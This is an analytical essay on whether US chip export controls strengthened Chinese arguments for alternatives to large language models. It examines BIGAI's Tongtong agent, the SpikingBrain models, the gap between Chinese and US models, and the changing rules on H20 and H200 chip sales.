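Part of the dispute is over what AGI means. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally define it as AI that is smart enough to do human work. METR's measurements bear directly on how close the models are to meeting that definition, but Zhu's definition is more demanding.

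Zhu also argued that the AI boom is a bubble, meaning that investors have paid too much, too early, for the future value of an immature technology. There is some evidence for this in China, where Graylin and colleagues report that companies earn little from running text models for domestic users. But a bubble concerns prices, and investors can overpay for a technology that works. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua drew this distinction in a June 2026 interview titled *AI不是泡沫，但AI公司有泡沫* ("AI is not a bubble, but AI companies have bubbles").

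Zhu's account of the bubble even gives China a reason to worry about compute. In the speech, he said Washington tolerates the bubble because the data centers, power grids and skilled people will stay in the United States after it bursts, as the fiber-optic networks did after the dot-com crash. If he is right, American companies will still have most of the world's computing power after the crash and can use it on whatever design works next. Chinese researchers would still have fewer chips, even if Chinese investors had avoided some losses.

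According to Tencent Tech, Zhu considers embodied AI the fourth in a series of bubbles, after the computer-vision companies of the 2010s, the metaverse and the "Battle of the Hundred Models". He therefore disagrees with much of the alternative program that officials fund most generously. The exhibitors at WAIC partly agreed, since they expected the crowded robot industry to consolidate within one or two years.

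Asked whether chips and compute were China's main bottleneck, Zhu said that chips were important and that China had to build hardware and software under its own control, but that people shouldn't blame every problem on a shortage of chips. In his view, compute has value only when it serves the right architecture and a real need. This is a milder position than staying out of a contest over compute. Zhu didn't say how much compute his own approach needs.

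His last objection was that large models lack social intelligence. He meant the ability to understand duties, rights and interests, work out what people intend, grasp what they leave unsaid, and take part in complicated cooperation. He regards this as the final barrier to AGI and thinks no current model has any of it.

"Blank" is surely too strong, since chatbots can usually explain a hint or a sarcastic remark well. Keeping the trust of a dozen people with conflicting interests for several months would be a much harder test, and one where doubts about the models are more reasonable.

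### Could a test prove him wrong?

Zhu gave Tencent Tech much the same definition of AGI as in 2025: a system that can do an unlimited range of tasks, sets its own goals, and is driven by its own values. He also expects an AGI to have physical common sense and social understanding, and to respect human values.

No test can confirm that a model can handle an unlimited range of tasks, because testers can only set a finite number. Zhu could make the requirement testable by agreeing in advance to a large random sample of unfamiliar tasks and a pass mark.

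Testers could check for self-set goals by leaving a system in a simulated house without instructions and watching what it does. A language model might do well if its developers had told it beforehand to look for useful things to do. Zhu would presumably object that the goal came from outside. But BIGAI's engineers also designed the value system that is supposed to drive their agent, so he would need to explain why the agent's goals count as its own and the language model's don't.

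The requirement about values is the argument's biggest problem. Zhu complained that people mistake outward performance for inner intelligence, and he thinks an AGI needs an explicit structure for values. If this is part of the definition, a language model without that structure can't be AGI however it behaves. The claim that large models will never reach AGI then can't be disproved by any evidence, but it also stops being useful for strategy, because a government worried about falling behind needs to know what the American systems will be able to do, not how they are structured internally.

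Zeng Yi's argument has the same weakness. In a well-known Chinese story, the 11th-century historian Sima Guang, as a boy, smashed a water jar to save a playmate from drowning. Zeng said that a trained AI would also carry out the rescue, but not through creative thought, because it would lack the boy's own experience of water and danger. He may be right about the difference, but it won't show up in any test of ability if the machine breaks the jar and the child lives.

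Zhu and Zeng could still turn their doubts into predictions, for example by naming a social task that no large model will manage by 2028. BIGAI already has a set of trials, the Tong Test, which outside examiners could give to the best large models and BIGAI's agent under the same conditions. If the large models did clearly worse, that would be much stronger evidence for Zhu and Zeng's view than an argument about definitions.

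### A design for the "post-language-model era"

Caixin's May 2026 commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* presents BIGAI's approach as China's chance to overtake. It describes large models as a first growth curve that is running into limits on compute and good text, and BIGAI's design as a second. It links the change of direction to American chip restrictions and predicts that AGI will arrive in 2030 and be unlike today's models. The commentary comes closer to the full argument for an alternative route than most of Zhu's statements do, because it combines the technical and strategic claims.

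The commentary is promotional, however. It devotes several paragraphs to a Shanghai start-up incubator that BIGAI launched with a venture capital firm in August 2025, and it quotes the incubator's general manager on how little power the brain uses. Both the institute and the incubator gain if investors believe that language models have no future.

The examples don't help the argument much either. The incubator's start-ups include companies that work on proteins, 3D modeling and railway inspection. Another, Infiniflow, makes RAGFlow, which finds relevant passages in a company's documents and passes them to a language model. RAGFlow is a sensible product, but its sales depend on language models.

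The commentary also cites Western critics of large models, including Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, and notes that David Silver raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. Silver led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind and wants machines to learn by reinforcement instead of from human data. If BIGAI spends about a billion yuan a year, Silver's company has raised enough to cover roughly eight years of BIGAI's budget. So Western researchers are already looking for other designs and have plenty of money to do it.

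### Tongtong

BIGAI calls its design CUV. C is the cognitive architecture, which organizes information and decisions. U covers abilities such as seeing, speaking, moving and learning. V is the value system, which determines the goals the agent sets itself. The institute showcases this design with Tongtong, an agent that looks like a small girl and runs mostly in simulated environments.

Zhu described Tongtong's development on the state broadcaster CGTN, in remarks transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. At first Tongtong's world was a desktop with toys, which it learned to pick up, move and pile into shapes. The developers then gave it a room to walk around in, and later a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine and a simulated family. They next added a kindergarten and an "AI Town", where Tongtong has had to go back and forth between residents to find out who was responsible for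 an incident.

This is a reasonable way to study how an agent builds on what it has learned. But the developers of a simulated world decide which objects it contains, how they behave and what counts as success. Moving the agent from a desk to a town makes the tasks harder without showing that it could cope with a town someone else had built.

In a June 2026 speech published by *China Science Daily*, *科技与人文深度融合，AI让生活更精彩* (Science and the Humanities in Deep Integration, AI Makes Life Better), Zhu said that Tongtong had reached the intelligence of a five- or six-year-old after improving in eight areas, including reasoning, movement and social intelligence. Tencent Tech was more careful, attributing this level to only some of Tongtong's abilities and specifying that the standard was the team's own.

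BIGAI built the agent, its world and the scale used to measure it. Child psychologists have tests with norms from thousands of children, and outside examiners could adapt some of them. Without independent testing of this kind, the age of "five or six" is best taken as the institute's own description of its progress. Even a real five-year-old's results would be hard to compare with those of a large model, because the model would be much better at algebra but unable to tie a shoelace.

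Tongtong's claimed age has also risen about as fast as a child's. Zhu put it at three or four in March 2024, and BIGAI released the latest version, Tongtong 3.0, two years later. At that rate, Tongtong would be nine or ten in 2030, the Caixin commentary's expected date for AGI. Progress could speed up, as it has for large models.

Zhu also said in June that agents based on Tongtong were being used in more than 20 fields, such as elder care and education, and that BIGAI's social simulator had helped with real traffic and evacuation problems. These products may be useful, but by his own argument about large models, that wouldn't make them AGI.

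To make the strategic case, BIGAI would also have to show that its agent can do more than a large model that used the same compute, or as much with less. Nobody is known to have run such a comparison.

### SpikingBrain

The best example of a brain-inspired system with published technical details is SpikingBrain, a pair of language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained both models on hundreds of C550 processors from the Chinese chip company MetaX. Two of the researchers work for MetaX, and Xu Bo, the institute's director, is one of the paper's two senior authors.

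The researchers built SpikingBrain from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters, rather than training it from scratch. They replaced parts of Qwen and trained the result on another 150 billion tokens. To make the larger, 76-billion-parameter model, they copied some of Qwen's layers into 16 experts, which became different from one another during training. This larger model uses about 12 billion parameters on each token.

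Pan and colleagues write that this took less than 2 percent of the compute needed to train from scratch. The smaller model shows what that means. At six operations per parameter per token, its additional training took about

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (150 \times 10^{9}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. If that is less than 2 percent of the full cost, training a comparable model from nothing would take more than 3 × 10²³. Alibaba had already paid for that part, so the 2 percent is only the cost of converting a large model into a different form.

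The biggest measured gain comes from a change to attention, the mechanism a model uses to refer back to earlier text. In a standard transformer, every token is compared with every token before it, so a text of 4 million tokens requires about 8 trillion comparisons in each attention layer. In half its layers, the smaller SpikingBrain looks back only about 4,000 tokens, which reduces the number to about 16 billion. In the other half it uses "linear attention", which folds all the earlier text into a summary of fixed size:

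$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

For each new token, the computer adds a small update, made from the vectors *k* and *v*, to the running summary *S*. It then uses a third vector, *q*, to read the information relevant to that token from the summary. Because the summary stays the same size, a long document takes no more memory than a short one, but details can get lost.

With these changes, the smaller model starts responding to a 4-million-token text more than 100 times sooner. Pan and colleagues compare linear attention to human memory and to the branches of a neuron, but the comparison is loose. Ordinary developers also use linear attention, and an engineer could have made the same change without ever thinking about neurons.

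The spikes come in afterward. In a standard model, each artificial neuron passes on a number with a fractional part. SpikingBrain turns that number, *x*, into a whole number of pulses:

$$s = \text{round}\left(\frac{x}{V}\right), \qquad V = \frac{\text{mean}(|x|)}{k}$$

Here *V* is the firing threshold, which rises and falls with the average strength of the signals, and *k* is a setting the developers choose. If the average is 2 and *k* is 4, the threshold is 0.5. A signal of 1.7 then produces three pulses, and a signal of 0.2 produces none.

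MetaX's processors, though, handle "three pulses" as the number 3 in a single step, without any actual pulses. The procedure amounts to rounding, which developers of conventional models also use to save memory and time. Converting the smaller model to spikes took one processor an hour and a half, so the conversion has almost no effect on how much compute training requires.

The energy saving from spikes depends on chips that stay idle when nothing fires, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. They found that 69 percent of positions in the pulse sequences were silent. A follow-up from the same team, *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), puts the smaller model's theoretical saving at more than 40-fold compared with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The practical saving will remain unknown until someone measures the model's electricity use on a suitable chip.

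Pan and colleagues report that the SpikingBrain models perform about as well as the open transformers they used for comparison. That is a respectable result for a converted model, but those transformers were far from the strongest available. The comparison also wasn't made at equal compute, which would require training a SpikingBrain and a conventional model from scratch with the same budget and text. No such test is known, so SpikingBrain gives little reason to think that imitating the brain produces more ability per unit of training.

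SpikingBrain is probably an example of efficient scaling, judging by what its developers would do with ten times as many chips. They present it as a step toward "efficient and scalable" large models. The project's clearest contribution to China's position was keeping a training run stable for weeks on Chinese processors. Developers of conventional models can learn from that too.

### How far Chinese models trail

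While the alternatives were at this stage, Chinese developers of large models stayed fairly close to the Americans. Their best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the strongest public American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by Yang Zhilin's company Moonshot, led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

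The true gap may be larger, because the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. In the leaked minutes from May, Liang Wenfeng put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind. A company can be closer in index scores than in its ability to train the next generation of models.

A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and Chinese models follow the same curve, a model six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's, and a model 12 months behind can handle tasks a tenth as long. This may be why observers disagree about whether the gap is widening or narrowing. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) described China in July as catching up. But even a constant lag in months can leave Chinese users with a growing disadvantage in what their models can do.

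The builders themselves have been cautious. Tang Jie, Yang and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent spoke at a Beijing summit in January (transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Du's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that speakers warned the gap with the best closed American models was still wide and might grow. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) reports that they put the chance of China taking the lead at no more than 20 percent.

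Du's title could mislead someone looking for support for Zhu. The executives thought chatting was reaching its limits as a way to use AI and wanted to build agents that carry out complex tasks. They weren't giving up on large models, which power the agents.

At WAIC six months later, practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and one rated them below Nvidia's H100. Chinese companies therefore still trained their leading models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, through partners abroad. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips, and at the conference it showed a system that links 8,192 of them. This helps with training but does less to reduce the cost of each token a model generates when people use it. Engineers also lose time adapting models to Chinese hardware.

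Graylin and colleagues call the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The developers wanted more high-end chips, and none in these accounts proposed abandoning large models in response.

If large models become good at AI research, American companies could also use their extra compute to run thousands of automated researchers to look for a better design. METR chose its tasks partly to track this possibility. The evidence that models can produce original ideas is less impressive so far. Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two leading models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

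For now, a small group of people with a good idea could still find a new route to AGI before AI models do. If models improve at research as quickly as they have at software and mathematics, that may not be true for long, and the side with more compute would also have an advantage in finding alternative routes.

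## Whether the chip controls strengthened the argument

The American chip controls made it easier to believe that China can't win a contest over computing power. There is much less evidence that the controls led more scientists to propose other routes to AGI, or that they increased funding for those routes. Many Chinese scientists doubted large models before October 2022, and so did Western researchers with plenty of chips. The Chinese companies most affected by the controls mainly tried to get more chips and make better use of them.

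An argument can grow stronger when more people make it, when it becomes more convincing, or when it leads to funding and policies. These don't always happen together. A scientist may give a new reason for an opinion they already held, and officials may fund robots without accepting any of the scientist's claims about AGI.

### How a shortage could make the argument more convincing

The chip controls are relevant only to the claim about resources. But a chip shortage makes the approach that needs the most chips less valuable, so it can change a sensible planner's choice even if the planner's view of the technology stays the same.

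Suppose a planner thinks that large models would give China a 40 percent chance of reaching AGI first with free access to chips and a 20 percent chance under the controls, while an alternative design would give it a 5 percent chance either way. The controls would then cut large models from eight times as promising as the alternative to four times. A planner who could back only one approach should still choose large models, but one who could back both would have more reason than before to spend something on the alternative. This invented example shows how the controls could strengthen the argument without making it right.

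The controls might also lower the 5 percent, since embodied AI, for example, needs advanced chips too.

### Analysts who credit the controls

A July article in The Washington Times (2025) makes the causal claim most directly. The reporter wrote that export controls had forced Chinese researchers to consider different systems from those being developed in the West, but cited no source for this and named no researcher who had changed direction. The reporter also wrote that China was interested because its own research on brain-inspired methods had shown promise.

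The article quotes William Hannas, the lead analyst of the CSET studies, but his reasons are technical. He thinks that adding parameters won't produce human-level AI and that developers will need to add modules and eventually a body. He also estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the Chinese government's AGI spending may go to alternative routes. He based this on the number of funding items in government documents for 2024 and 2025 because, as he acknowledged, nobody knows the exact spending.

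If a government funds four brain-research projects at 10 million yuan each and six computing centers at 1 billion yuan each, the alternatives make up 40 percent of the items but less than 1 percent of the spending. Hannas gave no comparable estimate for the years before the controls, so even an accurate figure couldn't show that the controls had raised the alternatives' share.

The same article gives an example of Chinese interest that predates the controls. In 2018 Z Advanced Computing, an American company with a brain-inspired method for recognizing images, won a competition supported by China's science ministry. Its founders say that a Chinese official then offered them $30 million for a fifth of the company if they moved its headquarters to China. They also say their method needs few examples and none of the chips that Washington later restricted. This is only the founders' account of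 one verbal offer, but if it is accurate, someone in China was willing to value such a company at $150 million four years before the controls.

Qian describes the Chinese vision of AGI, in which AI improves itself through contact with the physical world, as a bottom-up movement "driven by constraint in compute". If developers could reach AGI by having AI write better AI software, China's shortage of chips would be a central obstacle. Chinese researchers therefore have a motive to prefer theories in which robots and factories matter more and progress is slow enough for Chinese chips to catch up.

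The motive is believable, but Qian says only that there "might be strong incentives" of this kind, and also credits the official emphasis on using AI and the researchers' genuine beliefs. The evidence is mostly public statements, in which executives and scientists give other reasons. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argued that existing data contain only what people have already expressed, so AI needs the physical world to keep improving. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua was already studying embodied AI in the 1980s. Qian gives no example of a laboratory that dropped large models after losing access to chips, which would be much stronger evidence.

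### Counts from before and after 2022

Publication counts could show whether more Chinese scientists took up alternative routes after the controls. They would have to be compared with counts from other countries, because interest in AI grew everywhere. Suppose Chinese researchers published 200 papers on spiking networks in 2021 and 500 in 2025, while researchers elsewhere went from 300 to 600. If China's count had also doubled, it would have reached 400, so the controls might explain the other 100.

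Even those 100 papers might have another cause. If Chinese papers on large models had also outgrown foreign ones by a quarter, the extra papers on spiking networks would reflect the growth of Chinese AI research in general. Publication also lags funding, so papers from the projects that officials called for in 2020 could easily have appeared after the controls even if the controls had no effect on them.

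No published comparison of this kind is known. CSET's collection of 850 papers on broadly capable AI ends in 2022. The Research Almanac, a database of scientific publishing, lists 384 articles on AI and neuroscience from the Chinese Academy of Sciences between 2018 and 2023, just ahead of Harvard's 377. These are six-year totals, so they cannot show whether output changed after 2022. They are also a poor measure of brain-inspired AI, because the category includes the use of AI to study the brain. United Imaging Healthcare, the company with the most articles in the category, makes medical scanners.

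In brain science as a whole, China rose from sixth to second place by number of published articles after 2016, the year the China Brain Project began. That growth started long before the chip controls, and most of the articles have nothing to do with AGI.

The founding dates of institutes are a little more informative. BIGAI opened in 2020, and Peking University's institute in Wuhan opened in November 2022, so soon after the first controls that its founders must have planned it earlier. Several centers for embodied AI are newer, including one that Huawei opened in Shenzhen in 2024. The controls could have contributed to their founding, but by then large models had also made robots easier to instruct.

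About three-quarters of the Chinese AI researchers surveyed in 2020 already expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI, so that share had limited room to grow. Repeating the question today would be a better test of whether the chip controls persuaded more researchers than collecting quotations from prominent scientists.

### Critics with plenty of chips

Some Western researchers reached similar conclusions without facing a chip shortage. Yann LeCun argued in 2024 that models like ChatGPT would never reach human intelligence. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips. François Chollet, then at Google, complained that large language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" for other research. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, thought language models could not produce AGI on their own but might be useful parts of a larger system.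 Tang Jie and Zhang Yaqin hold much the same view.

Hannas and colleagues collected these criticisms alongside the Chinese ones. They say the two resemble each other because both groups face the same problems and Chinese scientists regularly exchange ideas with colleagues abroad. Shen Xiangyang, the former Microsoft executive, explicitly attributed his view of the existing technical route to the American critic Gary Marcus.

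Hannas and colleagues don't list the chip controls among the causes of Chinese doubts. They also recommend that the US government support alternatives to large models, so that the country doesn't depend on a single line of research. If a country with most of the world's computing power has reason to diversify its research, China would have reason to do so even without the controls.

The comparison also counts against the idea that national resources determine what researchers believe. Qian suggests that Americans imagine AGI as software because their country has many chips and fewer factories, but LeCun worked in those conditions and did not share that view. Google DeepMind and the American start-up World Labs are also building world models, which Qian describes as one part of the Chinese approach.

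The controls may still have made Chinese scientists who already doubted large models more willing to say so, or better able to get a hearing. The existence of Western critics shows only that the technical claim can arise without a chip shortage.

### What the companies did

Companies that build large models had the strongest incentive to get around the chip shortage. DeepSeek made its models more efficient and iFlytek trained on Chinese hardware, while others rented Nvidia chips abroad or bought smuggled ones. None of the leading developers appears to have given up large models for a different design.

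Some of them are adding to large models. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), wants to build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, and then give it hands and feet so that it can learn from the results of its actions. According to Qian, Z.ai has started to invest in AI for the physical world, but coding agents remain central to its work. Moonshot and MiniMax are also putting more effort into coding agents, even though Qian thinks a chip shortage should discourage that approach.

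Chinese companies' purchases suggest that they value computing power highly. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that, by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules allow. At list price, those cards cost more than $35 billion, about 250 times the billion yuan that BIGAI might spend in a year.

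Many of those cards may be for running finished models, so the order is a better sign of demand for today's products than of how the companies expect to reach AGI. A company with paying customers also can't wait 10 years for a new design. The companies' choices show what seemed practical under the controls, and a public institute with long-term funding might reasonably choose differently.

### Whether the calls faded when chips were on offer

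The US government has reopened chip sales to China twice since 2025. If the shortage were driving the calls for another route to AGI, those calls should have weakened when sales reopened.

The US government first reopened sales to China with the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rules. It began requiring a license for the chip in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant licenses. Chinese officials responded by questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

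In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Its processing score is almost seven times the H20's. Officials had normally refused licenses for such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that policy with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters must certify that the sales won't delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. For each chip, exporters can ship China at most half as many as they have shipped to customers in the United States.

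Beijing was slow to let the chips in. In January, Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks had described China as "rejecting" the H200. Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies by May, but in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

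Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported in August that each company had received about 10,000 chips. Their American licenses allowed up to 100,000 each, but China's planning agency had to approve every purchase and wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, awaiting shipment to the mainland. An H200 performs about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in storage had roughly a fifth of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated for all Chinese AI developers together.

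AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them, but she didn't give a reason or say whether the halt would be permanent.

The public case for another route developed as follows while the supply of chips changed:

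| Period | Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could legally buy | Public case for another route |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800, nearly as good for training as the restricted chips | Zhu Songchun asks for a national AGI program; the press account mentions no chip shortage |
| October 2023 to December 2025 | H20, with an interruption in 2025 | Zhu calls for a path suited to China's conditions, then for staying out of a contest over compute |
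| December 2025 to November 2026 | H200 with a license, though few reached the mainland | A Caixin commentary connects BIGAI's approach with the chip restrictions; Zhu says people shouldn't blame every problem on chips |

The change between the first two periods is the best evidence that the controls strengthened the argument. Zhu began to speak of a different course for China only after the 2023 revision, when the shortage had become serious. But this evidence consists of only a few statements, mostly from one scientist. American spending on large models also grew enormously over the same period, which would have made a contest over compute look harder for China to win even without the controls.

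The calls didn't fade after the H200 announcement, and the Caixin commentary appeared five months later. Zhu's tone on chips was milder in July 2026 than it had been in January 2025, though he may only have been answering a different question. This is a weak test of the causal claim because so few H200s arrived that a supporter can fairly say the shortage never ended.

The episode is more informative about the Chinese government. Officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should give priority to Chinese processors for running finished models, so by 2026 part of the shortage was Beijing's own choice. If officials thought bigger models were a dead end, they would have little reason to save the best chips for training them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports the view of Jacob Feldgoise,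 a Georgetown researcher, that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's superior hardware.

The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies through overseas data centers, which Washington announced on November 16, may soon provide a better test. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that data centers must identify their users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will face extra licensing requirements.

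Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several connected sites. Operators that already provide Chinese companies with significant computing power have 90 days from November 19 to get a license.

Rented chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese computing power. If companies lose most of them in 2027, the shortage will be sharper than any so far. If money and researchers then shift toward other designs, that will be good evidence that scarcity drives the argument, especially if no similar shift occurs in other countries.

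### Other explanations

ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the first controls, so simple before-and-after comparisons can't separate their effects. But ChatGPT affected the whole world, while the controls were aimed mainly at China. Venture investors put more than $36 billion into generative AI in 2023, more than twice the previous year's total, according to figures that Hannas and colleagues cite. Interest in AGI grew in many countries, which makes ChatGPT the better explanation for the surge of Chinese proposals that year. But ChatGPT doesn't explain why some Chinese writers later presented an alternative design as a way around the chip restrictions. The controls must have had some influence on that argument.

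The policy of self-reliance is older than both. It explains Beijing's reluctance to import H200s well, but it also diverts support away from alternative routes and toward chips, which are the target of the Five-Year Plan's "extraordinary measures." Officials who worry about dependence on Nvidia can fund Chinese chips, which would help the country's existing companies, or a new kind of AI that may never work.

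China's interest in embodied AI also has roots in industrial policy. In *China's Diverging AI Path*, Stokols traces it to two 2015 programs, Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus, through which officials wanted to apply digital technology to factories, vehicles and homes. In 2019 the scholar Jin Canrong argued that America's loss of industry was a serious weakness and that China's productive capacity was an advantage. Jin was therefore making the manufacturing part of the later argument three years before the controls.

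Local politics matters too. Beijing's Yizhuang district has installed cameras and radar at intersections to guide self-driving cars, although the system is expensive and its safety benefits are fairly small. A former Baidu planner told Stokols that the district wanted to support the company but couldn't buy its cars, so it bought software and computing infrastructure instead. In 2024, two years after the first controls, the founder of a Beijing start-up that makes self-driving wheelchairs told Stokols that the greatest obstacle to the company's plans was a lack of good AI software engineers.

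Research institutes also have to justify their budgets. Qian finds that state-backed laboratories describe AGI research as part of AI Plus. The chip shortage gives them another argument for funding, so the controls may have changed institutes' funding proposals more than what they build. The laboratories' reliance on AI Plus suggests they expect officials to fund economic benefits more readily than a way around the controls.

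The government also wants AI it can control. Zhu has argued that people fear AI because they distrust large models, and that a model must understand human values before China can safely use it in important parts of the economy. Officials might find this argument appealing however many chips China had. But they have continued to promote large models throughout the economy, so their concern about control has not been strong enough to make them choose another design.
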